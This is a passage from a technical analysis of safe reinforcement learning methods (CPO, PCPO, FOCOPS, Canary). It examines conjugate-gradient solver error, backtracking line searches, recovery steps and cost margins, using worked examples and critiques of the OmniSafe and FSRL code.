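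Both files, however, appear to contain a larger error in the same formulas. The CPO code computes the multiplier on the cost constraint as $(\lambda c-r)/s$, where the derivation gives $(\lambda c+r)/s$. The minus sign fits the minimising convention in the appendix of Achiam and colleagues, but the code's $g$ is the gradient of the reward. In the running example, even with exact solutions, the code would set the multiplier to zero and propose the TRPO step, which exceeds the linearised limit by 0.05.

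The PCPO code has the right sign but seems to use the wrong reward direction. A variable named for $H^{-1}g$ holds $H$ times the solution $x$, which is approximately $g$. In the running example, the code would propose $(0.175,\,0.1)$, which is 0.3 over the linearised limit and has a quadratic KL of 0.066, more than six times $\delta$. OmniSafe runs a line search after both algorithms, and the search has to shorten steps like these. Results from this code are therefore weak evidence about how much harm truncated conjugate gradient does.

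### The Grid experiment

Yang and colleagues investigated solver error after an unexpected result in Grid, one of their traffic tasks. The policy controls the traffic lights of a road network and earns reward for letting many vehicles through, but no light may stay red for more than seven consecutive seconds. They expected PCPO with the KL projection to earn less reward than TRPO, which ignores the constraint, and it did. But PCPO also violated the constraint more than TRPO did.

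They attributed this to an ill-conditioned Fisher matrix, which made $H^{-1}b$ inaccurate after 10 iterations of conjugate gradient, so the projection moved the policy in a poor direction. To check, they trained with 10 and with 20 iterations and tracked the condition number, the error in $H^{-1}b$, the reward and the constraint. The matrix was ill-conditioned, and with 20 iterations the error was smaller and the policy satisfied the constraint better. They kept 10 iterations in their main experiments as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

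The comparison is good evidence that solver accuracy affected cost in this task. It doesn't separate the possible causes, because doubling the iterations improves $x$, $p$ and the agreement between the two values of $r$ at once. An inaccurate $p$ isn't a sufficient explanation either, because if $r$ comes from the reward solve, the step meets the linearised limit for any $p$ with $b^{\top}p>0$.

A mismatch in $r$ would be consistent with the improvement from 10 to 20 iterations, since the mismatch shrinks as both solutions converge. Yang and colleagues write their update with an exact $H^{-1}$, so the formula doesn't show which solve their program used to compute $r$.

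Neither cause readily explains why PCPO did worse than TRPO. Moving along $-p$ always lowers the linearised cost, because $b^{\top}p=p^{\top}Hp$ for a truncated solution. PCPO's correction may be too small, but a single update can't have a higher linearised cost than the TRPO step it started from. The extra violations must therefore come from something the linearised cost leaves out, such as curvature or sampling error, or from the two algorithms reaching different policies over many updates.

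One possibility is that an inaccurate $p$ makes the projection too long. Removing an excess cost $E$ changes the policy by a quadratic KL of $E^2/2s$, and stopping early makes $s$ too small. In the variation with $b=(1,1)$, removing an excess of 0.15 requires a KL of 0.009 with the exact $p$ and 0.014 with the $p$ from one iteration. Grid's cost limit of zero would make this worse, because PCPO has to project at almost every update.

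An exact solution would have been a useful comparison. The layer sizes that Yang and colleagues give imply that the Grid policy has about 2,900 parameters, so its $H$ would take up about 34 megabytes. A computer could store that matrix and solve the linear system directly. Running PCPO with that solution would show how many of the violations remain without solver error.

### Why the L² projection often violated less

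The $L^2$ projection uses $b$ directly, so the only cross term is $b^{\top}x$, and the step ends exactly on the linearised limit however inaccurate $x$ is. In the running example with one conjugate gradient iteration, the projection gives $(0.025,\,0.034)$, with no excess cost.

The size of the policy, which Yang and colleagues blame for errors in $H$, can't fully explain the $L^2$ projection's lower violations on the Grid task. The point-mass policy has almost as many parameters as the Grid policy, but the $L^2$ projection had no such advantage there. The conditioning of $H$ could still differ greatly between the two tasks, because it also depends on the states and on how the network responds to them.

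Stopping early doesn't by itself explain the difference between the projections either. After one iteration, conjugate gradient returns a multiple of $b$, so the KL projection is identical to the $L^2$ projection, provided that $r$ comes from the reward solve. Further iterations gradually turn it into the true KL projection. Stopping early therefore moves the KL projection towards the $L^2$ projection, which kept to the limit better. The mismatch in $r$ is a more plausible cause, because it affects only the KL projection.

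The $L^2$ projection also lost its advantage on cost in a harder test, where Yang and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and shrank the safe area in the two point-mass tasks. Only the KL version satisfied the constraint with the highest reward. The $L^2$ version's cost fluctuated widely in the circle task, and its policy settled at a low reward in the gathering task.

They propose monitoring the singular values of $H$ to choose between the projections. For the KL projection, their analysis guarantees a reward improvement when the smallest singular value is above $L\eta/2$, where $L$ limits the curvature of the reward and $\eta=\sqrt{2\delta/q}$. An ill-conditioned $H$ can easily have a smallest singular value below this threshold.

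For the $L^2$ projection, they conclude that the condition number must be below $2\|g\|^2/(L^2\delta)$, but their proof mistakenly replaces the largest singular value of $H^{-1}$ with the smallest singular value of $H$ instead of its reciprocal. The corrected argument gives only an upper bound on the smallest singular value of $H$, which an ill-conditioned matrix satisfies more easily than a well-conditioned one. The analysis therefore gives no reason to avoid the $L^2$ projection when $H$ is ill-conditioned.

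## What the backtracking line search catches and misses

A proposed step can turn out worse than predicted because the cost curves, because the true KL exceeds its quadratic approximation, or because the solver stopped early. To check for this, CPO (Achiam et al.) ends every update, including recovery steps, with a backtracking line search. Before accepting a step, the program loads the new parameters into the network, recomputes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence on the same batch, and shortens the step if either is too large.

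### How the search works

The search tries the parameters $\theta_k+f\Delta$, beginning with the full step, $f=1$. After each failure it multiplies $f$ by a fixed shrink factor, which is 0.8 in OmniSafe's CPO code. A step passes if it meets these conditions on the batch:

1. The surrogate cost rises by at most $\max(-c,\,0)$.
2. The average KL divergence is at most $\delta$.
3. The surrogate reward doesn't fall. The code checks this only if the current policy is under its cost limit.

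A policy with slack may therefore use all of it. A policy over the limit cannot raise its cost but doesn't have to lower it. The code has the correct sign, although the comment above it gives the cost bound as $\max(0,\,c)$, which would let a policy over the limit go further over.

OmniSafe's CPO update makes up to 20 line search attempts, so the smallest fraction of the proposed step it tries is $0.8^{19}\approx0.014$. This overrides the default of 15 listed on the library's reference page, *Second Order Algorithms*, at which the smallest fraction would be $0.8^{14}\approx0.044$. If all 20 attempts fail, the code sets the step to zero and the policy doesn't change.

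OmniSafe's source code compares the KL divergence with the target itself, whereas its documentation page for CPO shows a looser check at 1.5 times the target. The code also measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one, as TRPO does, although CPO defines its trust region by the divergence from the new policy to the old. In the Gaussian version of the two-parameter example, CPO's full step has a KL of 0.0093 in TRPO's direction, so OmniSafe's KL check would accept it. The KL in CPO's direction is 0.0106, which is 6% over the target, so a check in that direction would shorten the step by a fifth.

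Because of the unit mismatch described earlier, the cost check will rarely reject a step for a policy under its limit, unless something else rescales the cost advantages. For a policy over the limit, the code compares the change in cost with zero, so the units don't matter. The examples below assume consistent units.

### Backtracking on a curved cost

In the running example with the curved cost $2x+3y^2$, the policy has 0.05 of slack and CPO proposes the step $(0.025,\,0.132)$. A fraction $f$ of that step changes the surrogate cost by

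$$0.05f+0.0525f^2.$$

| Attempt | $f$ | Surrogate cost change | Within the slack of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1025 | No |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.0736 | No |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.0535 | No |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.0394 | Yes |

The search accepts the third reduction, and the policy ends 0.0106 under its limit instead of 0.0525 over. Shortening the step works well against curvature error because that error shrinks with $f^2$, while the predicted change shrinks with $f$.

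Backtracking reduces the predicted reward gain from 0.182 to 0.093, so the policy needs about two such updates to match the gain predicted for one full step. Part of this loss comes from the coarse shrink factor, since any fraction up to 0.61 would have passed. With a factor of 0.8, the accepted step can be up to 20% shorter than necessary. A factor closer to 1 would reduce this shortfall but take more attempts to reach the same fraction.

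### Shortening keeps the direction

The search can only shorten the step that the program proposed, so it cannot correct a poor direction. The table shows several proposals after backtracking on the curved cost, and the best step that satisfies both the surrogate limit and the quadratic trust region.

| Proposal | $\Delta$ | Accepted $f$ | Surrogate cost change | Predicted reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
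| CPO | (0.025, 0.132) | 0.512 | 0.039 | 0.093 |
| CPO after one conjugate gradient iteration, $r$ from the cost solve | (0.042, 0.057) | 0.512 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| TRPO | (0.05, 0.1) | 0.410 | 0.046 | 0.082 |
| PCPO | (0.025, 0.1) | 0.64 | 0.044 | 0.096 |
| Best possible step | (−0.005, 0.141) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.131 |

All four proposals end under the limit after the search, so it catches the solver error in the second row as well as the error from curvature. Because of a sign error, OmniSafe's CPO code would propose the step in the TRPO row here. The search makes that step safe too, so the training curves show slow progress instead of violations, which is one reason such a bug can go unnoticed.

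None of the shortened steps comes close to the best one, which lowers the first parameter slightly to pay for a longer move along the second. No fraction of CPO's step does that. (PCPO's small lead over CPO is an accident of the shrink factor. With the largest fraction that passes, CPO would gain 0.111 and PCPO 0.105.)

The next update can correct an error in direction caused by curvature. After the accepted CPO step, the cost gradient is $(2,\,0.41)$ instead of $(2,\,0)$, and CPO's next proposal is $(-0.022,\,0.134)$, which does lower the first parameter. But a systematic error, such as a biased advantage estimate or a bug in the formula, will distort the next proposal much as it distorted this one.

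### Stalled updates

As the policy approaches its limit, the same curvature has to fit into less slack:

| Slack | Reductions | Accepted $f$ | Predicted gain, full step | Predicted gain, accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.512 | 0.182 | 0.093 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.328 | 0.151 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.107 | 0.142 | 0.015 |
| 0.0001 | 15 | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.005 |
| 0 | No fraction passes | 0 | 0.141 | 0 |

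With the reference page's default of 15 attempts, the row with 0.0001 of slack would fail as well.

A policy with no slack is exactly on its cost limit, so whether it can move depends only on the sign of the cost's curvature along the step. Here the surrogate cost rises by $0.06f^2$, which is positive for every step fraction $f$, so the update fails the cost check however many times the line search shrinks it. If the cost curved downwards, the full step would pass the check.

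A stalled update wastes a whole batch of experience because it leaves the policy unchanged. The stall may end with the next batch, which gives new estimates of $c$ and the gradients. If the new $c$ happens to show some slack, the policy can move again, even if that slack is only noise.

The KL check is much less likely to cause a stall. The divergence is roughly proportional to $f^2$, so a fraction of 0.014 reduces it about 4,800-fold. However, OmniSafe's code does stall if the KL is not finite, for example because it overflows. The code then skips the line that shortens the step, retries the same step until it runs out of attempts, and leaves the policy unchanged.

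### Errors that the batch can't reveal

The search recomputes the surrogate with the new network but reuses the states, actions and advantage estimates from the old batch, so it can't detect errors already in those data. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) overstates what the search achieves when it describes CPO as able to "nearly guarantee hard constraints via a line search method". An accepted step is guaranteed only to keep the sampled surrogate cost within the allowed range. Even a perfect check would limit only the average cost, so individual runs could still exceed the limit.

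The clearest error that the line search misses comes from the shift in visited states. In the earlier example of the robot in the strip, the step passes the surrogate check, but the true cost ends up over the limit.

The line search also misses noise in $c$, because it uses the same $c$ for every fraction of the step it tries. In their humanoid experiments, Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 time steps per update and runs of up to 1,000 steps, or 50 full-length runs. If the discounted cost of a run had a standard deviation of 10, equal to the limit, the average over 50 runs would typically be off by 1.4. A batch with unusually low costs would make the estimated slack too large at every fraction.

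Noise in the gradients is harder to notice, because the program uses the same samples to choose the step and to test it. Suppose the policy is already the best available, so the true reward gradient is zero. The estimated gradient won't be zero, and the step it produces will look like an improvement on the samples that produced it. A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. For $n$ parameters, $N$ independent samples and advantages with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ that are unrelated to the actions, the apparent gain in the average advantage is about

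$$\sigma_A\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}.$$

The largest possible gain from any step in the trust region is about $\sigma_A\sqrt{2\delta}$. The point-mass policies in the CPO experiments had about 2,800 parameters and used 50,000 samples per update, so chance alone could produce an apparent gain of 24% of that maximum. Most of this apparent gain would also show up in the reward check. Consecutive time steps are similar, so the effective number of samples is smaller and the effect is probably larger.

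Biased advantages have the same effect on the search. The exaggerated cost gradients that Achiam and colleagues reported led to unsafe steps even though their algorithm includes the line search, which is direct evidence that its checks don't protect against bad estimates.

With a second batch from the current policy, the line search would no longer test a step on the same samples used to choose it. It still wouldn't detect how the step changes which states the policy visits, because both batches would come from the policy before the step.

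### CPO with and without the search

Yang and colleagues trained CPO with and without the line search at $\delta=0.01$, which is 100 times the step size in their main experiments. Without the search, the reward varied more between runs, especially in the point-mass circle task, but the policies learned to satisfy the constraint slightly faster. They conclude that the search makes CPO more conservative, because it usually leads to smaller steps.

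One plausible reason that removing the line search sped up constraint satisfaction is that the search also shortens steps that reduce cost. If a policy is over its cost limit and the full correction fails the KL check, the search makes the correction smaller. But the experiment compares whole training runs, so it doesn't show which check shortened the steps or how often.

Yang and colleagues also conjecture that the search would make little difference with a smaller $\delta$, but they didn't test this. The running example partly supports the conjecture. At $\delta=0.0001$ with a slack of 0.005, CPO's full step would raise the curved cost by 0.0055. The search would accept the step after one reduction instead of three, and the policy would lose 20% of its predicted gain instead of 49%. But a policy exactly on its limit would stall at either step size, because any rise in cost fails the check.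 The conjecture is most plausible for a policy with plenty of slack.

### Searches in other implementations

PCPO as published has no line search, but OmniSafe's PCPO code adds the one from CPO, allowing up to 200 attempts and leaving out the reward check. In the running example, the published algorithm would end 0.03 over the curved cost limit with a predicted gain of 0.15. With the search, it would end 0.006 under the limit with a gain of 0.096. A benchmark that uses this code therefore tests a more cautious algorithm than the one in the paper.

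The budget of 200 backtracking steps also hides stalls. The last step fraction would be about $5\times10^{-20}$, but single-precision arithmetic rounds the parameter change to zero long before the fraction gets that small. The old and new policies are then identical, so the cost difference and KL divergence between them are both zero, and the code accepts the step and would log a success even though the policy hadn't changed.

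FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, runs the same three checks in its CPO code with the same shrink factor, but allows only 10 attempts. It also rescales the proposed step to length 1 in parameter space before the search begins. This discards the step length computed from the Lagrange multipliers, so the search alone determines how far the policy moves.

If all 10 attempts fail, the code doesn't appear to restore the old parameters, so the last step it tried stays in the network even though that step failed the checks. In the running example, CPO's step has length 0.135, and the shortest step the FSRL search tries has length $0.8^9\approx0.134$. That shortest step's surrogate cost change is 0.102, so it fails like the nine before it, and the policy ends 0.052 over its limit, almost exactly where it would have ended without a search.

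## Updates that start from a policy over the cost limit

When a step ends over the limit, the next update starts with a positive constraint value $c$. In the running example with the curved cost $2x+3y^2$ and no line search, CPO's step ends 0.0525 over, so the next update starts with $c=0.0525$. Yang and colleagues note that training can also begin over the limit, because a random initial policy may violate the constraint. $c$ can then be much larger than a single bad step would make it.

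When the policy is far over the cost limit, CPO still keeps its step inside the trust region, so the policy may remain over the limit after the update. PCPO always steps to the linearised limit, even if that takes it outside the trust region.

### How far one update can lower the cost

A step inside the quadratic trust region can lower the linearised cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, which is 0.141 in the running example. A policy that is 0.0525 over its limit can therefore get back within it in one ordinary CPO step.

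Yang and colleagues write that CPO's update becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint, but this happens only if $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\delta s}$. Achiam and colleagues note that the update is sometimes still feasible after a bad step, in which case CPO recovers automatically.

Curvature alone is unlikely to make the next update infeasible. If a policy starts within its limit, the curvature error puts it at most $\kappa\delta$ over the limit. If $s$ stays about the same, this exceeds $\sqrt{2\delta s}$ only when $\delta>2s/\kappa^2$. With $\kappa=6$, as in the curved example, $\delta$ would have to be above 0.056, more than five times CPO's setting. A poor initial policy or a large error from the shift in visited states is a more likely cause.

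### CPO's recovery step

If $c$ is larger than $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, CPO proposes

$$\Delta_{\text{rec}}=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

and then runs its line search. This is the step that lowers the linearised cost the most within the trust region. The reward gradient $g$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the step ignores what it does to the reward.

In the running example with $c=0.2$, the recovery step is $(-0.071,\,0)$. It reaches the quadratic KL limit of 0.01 and leaves a predicted violation of 0.059. The predicted reward falls by 0.141.

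Achiam and colleagues call this approach principled because it uses the direction that the ordinary step approaches as the feasible region shrinks to nothing. As $c$ rises towards 0.141, the part of the plane inside the ellipse shrinks to the single point $(-0.071,\,0)$. CPO's ordinary step approaches that point, so the step doesn't jump when the algorithm switches to recovery.

Some later methods change the recovery step. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* adds the reward gradient to it, to keep the recovered policy's reward close to that of the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* has two recovery steps because it limits both the average cost and a stricter measure of risk. It reduces the average cost until some policy in the trust region meets the limit on that cost, and only then works on the stricter measure.

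### PCPO's projection

PCPO has no separate recovery step and projects onto the plane however far away it is. With the KL metric, the part of the final step that reaches the plane and the part that slides along it are perpendicular as measured by $H$, so their quadratic KLs add up:

$$\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta=\frac{c^2}{2s}+\delta\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{qs}\Big).$$

This holds whenever the projection moves the policy. The table compares the two algorithms in the running example for several starting violations. In every row, CPO's quadratic KL is 0.01 and PCPO's predicted violation after the step is zero.

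| $c$ | CPO step | Predicted violation left by CPO | CPO reward change | PCPO step | PCPO quadratic KL | PCPO reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (−0.025, 0.132) | 0 | +0.082 | (−0.025, 0.1) | 0.00625 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | (−0.05, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | (−0.05, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.14 | (−0.07, 0.02) | 0 | −0.12 | (−0.07, 0.1) | 0.0148 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | (−0.071, 0) | 0.059 | −0.141 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.025 | −0.1 |
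| 0.5 | (−0.071, 0) | 0.359 | −0.141 | (−0.25, 0.1) | 0.13 | −0.4 |

At $c=0.2$, PCPO's step has no predicted violation remaining and a smaller predicted loss of reward than CPO's, but its quadratic KL is two and a half times $\delta$. PCPO's step leaves the trust region whenever $c$ exceeds 0.1. For $c$ between 0.1 and 0.141, a step inside the region can still reach the limit, and CPO takes such a step.

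Reducing $\delta$ barely shortens PCPO's step, because $\delta$ controls only the reward stage. At $\delta=0.0001$, the value Yang and colleagues used, the step from $c=0.2$ is $(-0.1,\,0.01)$ and its quadratic KL is 0.02, or 200 times $\delta$. Their argument that a small $\delta$ makes the linearisation accurate therefore doesn't apply to a policy that starts well over its limit.

The step also grows when the cost gradient is small. With $b=(0.2,\,0)$ instead of $(2,\,0)$, $s$ is 100 times smaller, and correcting a violation of 0.2 requires lowering the first parameter by 1, which gives a quadratic KL of about 2. This could happen to a robot so far outside its safe region that no single action changes the cost much. CPO's recovery step would stay at a quadratic KL of $\delta$ but lower the predicted cost by only 0.014.

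### The bound on PCPO's step

Yang and colleagues state a bound on how far the KL projection can move a policy that starts over its limit:

$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k)\ \le\ \delta+\frac{c^2}{2s}.$$

For $c=0.2$ this gives 0.03, compared with the step's quadratic KL of 0.025.

Their proof uses an intermediate policy, obtained by projecting the reward-improved policy onto the set of policies whose surrogate cost is no higher than the current policy's. The current policy belongs to this set, so by their result for policies within the limit, the intermediate policy is at most $\delta$ away from it. An identity for KL divergences then relates the final policy's distance from the current policy to the intermediate policy's distance from the current policy, the distance between the intermediate and final policies, and a cross term.

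The result is written as an inequality, but three steps of the proof are approximations. The first treats the KL divergence as symmetric. The second replaces the distance between the intermediate and final policies with its quadratic approximation, which produces the $c^2/2s$ term. Yang and colleagues justify this second step for small violations, but the bound matters most when the violation is large. The third drops the cross term because $\delta$ is small.

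The bound holds for the quadratic KL, since the exact formula above never exceeds it, but it can fail for the true KL. Suppose the cost of a one-dimensional Gaussian policy falls only when its standard deviation increases, the reward depends only on its mean, and the violation is large enough that the projection has to raise the log standard deviation by 0.5. With $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.26, but the true KL of the computed step is about 0.37.

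Putting the KL bound into the earlier worst-case argument gives a bound on the new policy's cost:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\Big(\delta+\frac{c^2}{2s}\Big)}.$$

The guarantee weakens as the starting violation grows, although the target limit stays the same. At $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, the allowed excess in the example rises from $5{,}629\,\epsilon$ for a policy within its limit to $9{,}749\,\epsilon$ at $c=0.2$. At $\delta=0.0001$, it rises about 14-fold, from $563\,\epsilon$ to $7{,}980\,\epsilon$.

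These bounds apply only to the KL projection. In the variation with $b=(1,\,1)$, a violation of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.026 at $\delta=0.01$. The KL projection's step is within this bound, with a quadratic KL of 0.017, but the $L^2$ projection's step exceeds it, with 0.034.

### Why a longer correction is less reliable

Curvature error grows with the square of the step, so it can cancel a larger share of a longer correction. Suppose the surrogate cost in the running example changes by $2x+4x^2$, so each further cut in the first parameter lowers the cost by less. From $c=0.2$, CPO's recovery step lowers the cost by 0.121 instead of the predicted 0.141. PCPO's step lowers it by 0.16 instead of the predicted 0.2, an error twice as large as CPO's.

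PCPO still ends closer to the limit here, 0.04 over compared with CPO's 0.079. With three times the curvature, both would end about 0.12 over, because PCPO's longer step would go past the point where the cost is lowest.

A smaller $\delta$ makes CPO's prediction more accurate but not PCPO's. With the cost $2x+4x^2$, curvature cancels 14% of CPO's predicted correction at $\delta=0.01$ and 1.4% at $\delta=0.0001$. For PCPO it cancels 20% in both cases, because the length of the correction depends on $c$. PCPO's longer step also shifts the visited states further, which makes the surrogate itself less accurate.

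Backtracking would shorten PCPO's step, but it would also leave part of the violation uncorrected. If a search keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of a step that aims exactly at the limit, the linearised violation afterwards is

$$c+b^{\top}(\alpha\Delta)=(1-\alpha)\,c.$$

Reducing the quadratic KL from 0.025 to 0.01 requires $\alpha$ to be at most 0.63, which leaves 0.074 of the original 0.2 constraint violation. This is more than the 0.059 left by CPO's recovery step, because PCPO uses part of its KL to improve reward.

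OmniSafe adds a line search to PCPO. With a correctly computed step, this search would accept a fraction $\alpha=0.512$ of the step, leaving a predicted violation of 0.098. For much larger violations, the shortened step lowers the cost by nearly $\sqrt{2\delta s}$ per update, about as much as CPO's recovery step. PCPO therefore loses most of its speed advantage in returning to the limit when a benchmark adds this search.

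### Is CPO's recovery too slow?

Yang and colleagues argue that CPO's recovery step may be slow to satisfy the constraint. If the cost were linear, CPO would need two updates to correct a violation of 0.2 in the running example, and PCPO would need one. Each extra update requires another batch of experience from a policy that is over its limit, which matters if violations do real damage.

However, their main experiments used $\delta=0.0001$ for every algorithm. At that setting, CPO would need 15 updates for the same correction, while PCPO would still need one. They report that in the point-mass circle task, PCPO had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO with the same reward improvement. If the policies spent much of their training over the limit, the choice of $\delta$ could account for part of that gap.

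The case for CPO is that a short step keeps the new policy where CPO's estimates are most accurate, and the cost can be measured again before the next step. CPO's recovery step leaves a predicted violation of 0.059 in the example, so its worst-case bound on the excess is $0.059+5{,}629\,\epsilon$. For the same $\epsilon$, this is also lower than PCPO's bound of $9{,}749\,\epsilon$ unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.000014. But both bounds are far too loose to show which algorithm would exceed the limit by less in practice.

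### When cost reduction locks in a low reward

Ignoring reward during recovery can do lasting harm. *Safety-Biased Policy Optimisation* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025), which introduced SB-TRPO, gives an example with two states and a cost limit of zero. Choosing an action $a$ in the first state raises the expected cost as long as the policy might also choose $a$ in the second.

They prove that exact CPO updates never raise the probability of $a$ in the first state. If a recovery step did raise it, leaving that probability alone and making the same change in the second state would give a lower cost and a smaller KL divergence, so the step couldn't have been the best way to reduce cost. Recovery also never ends, because lowering a probability to zero would require an infinite KL divergence.

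To see how much reward this could lose, suppose $a$ in the first state leads to the second, and anything else ends the run with no reward. In the second state, $a$ has a cost of 1 and the alternative earns a reward of 1. The best policy always chooses $a$ in the first state and never in the second, earning a reward of 1 at no cost.

With both probabilities starting at 50%, no discounting and many small recovery steps, the policy learns to avoid $a$ in the second state. Until it does, visiting that state raises the expected cost, so the probability of $a$ in the first state also falls, from 50% to 33%, and the reward settles at 0.33. If the policy starts out choosing $a$ 90% of the time in the second state, the reward settles at 0.09.

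The proof depends on two details that differ from CPO in practice. Kanwar and colleagues measure the KL divergence in TRPO's direction. In the direction CPO uses, a small probability can drop to zero at a finite KL, so recovery can end. CPO also tests feasibility with the linearised cost. In the version with these rewards and $\delta=0.01$, the update would pass that test once the cost fell below about 0.03, and CPO would start increasing the probability of $a$ in the first state again. The example is still a fair criticism of the recovery step, which does nothing to restore lost reward.

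Kanwar and colleagues also tested CPO with a cost limit of zero on seven simulated robot tasks, and its average reward was negative in five of them. In a task where a car drives in a circle, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it. Kanwar and colleagues take this as a sign that CPO spent much of its training in recovery, but an ordinary CPO step can also lower the reward, as in the running example at $c=0.14$.

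PCPO's average reward was negative in the same five tasks. The published algorithm has no recovery step, so recovery probably doesn't fully explain the negative rewards. PCPO's average cost was also higher than CPO's in all seven tasks, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues found in their own tasks.

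## Methods that avoid or compensate for these errors

The simplest remedy is to keep CPO's approximations but aim each step below the real cost limit, so an update can miss its target and still satisfy the constraint. Other methods compute the step differently, which removes some errors but can introduce new ones.

### Cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues build a safety margin into the cost. They add a non-negative term $F$ to the cost of every transition from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$,

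$$C^{+}(s,a,s')=C(s,a,s')+F(s,a,s'),$$

and apply the limit $d$ to the expected discounted sum of $C^{+}$. Since $F$ is never negative, a policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost also meets it on the real one, and the discounted sum of $F$ is the margin.

In the experiments, $F$ is the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. A learned model, updated at every iteration, predicts this probability. For the ant, the real cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the strip, while $F$ rises as the ant approaches the edge. The cost gradient therefore carries information about near misses as well as violations.

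The running example with the curved cost $2x+3y^2$ shows how large a margin CPO might need. Suppose shaping lowers the target by a fixed margin and leaves $b$ unchanged. CPO's full step then satisfies the real limit once the margin reaches 0.06, which is more than the slack of 0.05. At that margin the step is $(-0.005,\,0.141)$ and its predicted reward gain is 0.131, equal to that of the best possible step in the line search comparison. Backtracking gained only 0.093. Doubling the margin would reduce the gain to 0.054.

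The right size for the margin is hard to choose because it depends on the curvature and the shift in visited states, and a predicted failure probability measures neither. That probability also doesn't shrink with $\delta$, as the curvature error does. The margin is permanent, so the policy gives up some reward even when its steps have become too small to overshoot. In an ablation by Achiam and colleagues, cost shaping compensated for nearly all of CPO's excess cost, which was already small without it.

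### A margin based on how much the cost varies

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* sets the margin from the spread of costs between runs. Its algorithm, Canary, aims to keep the probability that a run's cost exceeds a limit $\ell$ below a threshold $\varepsilon$. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability using only the mean cost $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the shape of the distribution. The resulting constraints are

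$$B=\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2-(\ell-\mu)^2\le0,\qquad \mu\le\ell,$$

which together amount to $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{1/\varepsilon-1}\le\ell$. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

CPO's surrogate can't estimate the variance directly because the variance is not a sum of costs over time steps. Canary adds the cost accumulated so far, $y_t$, to the state and defines an extra, undiscounted cost of $c_t^2+2y_tc_t$ at each step, where $c_t$ is the ordinary cost. If two steps each have an ordinary cost of 1, their extra costs are 1 and 3, which sum to 4, the square of the total ordinary cost. The program can estimate the average of this squared total as it would an ordinary cost.

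After that, Canary keeps CPO's approximations. Linearising the surrogate for $B$ introduces one new error, which is conservative. The surrogate subtracts the square of the predicted change in mean cost, divided by $\varepsilon$, and dropping this term makes $B$ look larger than it is. The network's curvature can still cause errors in either direction.

The margin was wide enough to cover a failure to meet the computed constraint. In two of the three test tasks, all 30 training runs settled with $B$ above zero, and the median distance from the mean to the limit was 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations instead of the required 7. Even so, only 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes exceeded the cost limit, below the 2% allowed.

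CPO's rates in the same two tasks were 3.0% and 6.0%. In the third task, the rates were 1.6% for Canary and 4.1% for CPO. Canary's lower rates came with lower reward, which was 60% below CPO's in the first task, 67% below in the second and 30% below in the third.

This CPO baseline limited an indicator equal to 1 if a run exceeded $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, rather than the expected cost. When 2% of runs exceed the limit, a batch of 50 contains one such run on average, so the estimates are very noisy. The comparison therefore mainly reflects sampling error. Ordinary CPO with a lowered cost limit would have better tested whether the variance-based margin justifies its added complexity.

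### FOCOPS: solving for the policy first

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS), list three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the Taylor approximations, and the use of conjugate gradient in place of an exact matrix inverse. They designed FOCOPS to remove the last two. Their list omits the error from using the old policy's states in the surrogate, and FOCOPS keeps that surrogate.

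FOCOPS first looks for the best policy among all possible policies, including those that the network can't represent. The surrogate reward and cost are linear in the action probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex, so the problem has an exact solution if the current policy is within its limit:

$$\pi^{*}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

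As in CPO, $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the KL constraint and $\nu$ is the multiplier for the cost constraint. $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two actions are equally likely, with reward advantages of 1 and −1 and cost advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. With $\lambda=1.5$, the first action's probability rises to 79% at $\nu=0$ and 66% at $\nu=1$, and stays at 50% at $\nu=2$.

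The program then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$, using gradient descent on the average KL divergence between the two policies. This needs neither a linearised constraint nor a Fisher matrix. It introduces a new error, the remaining difference between the network's policy and $\pi^*$, because the network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ and training may stop too early. Zhang and colleagues give the same worst-case cost bound as CPO, but it applies to $\pi^*$, not to the network's policy.

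The practical algorithm also departs from the exact solution. Finding the correct prices requires $Z(s)$, which is often a high-dimensional integral over actions. Zhang and colleagues instead keep $\lambda$ fixed and adjust $\nu$ before each policy update:

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\!\big(0,\ \nu+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. (They also cap $\nu$, but removing the cap barely affected performance.)

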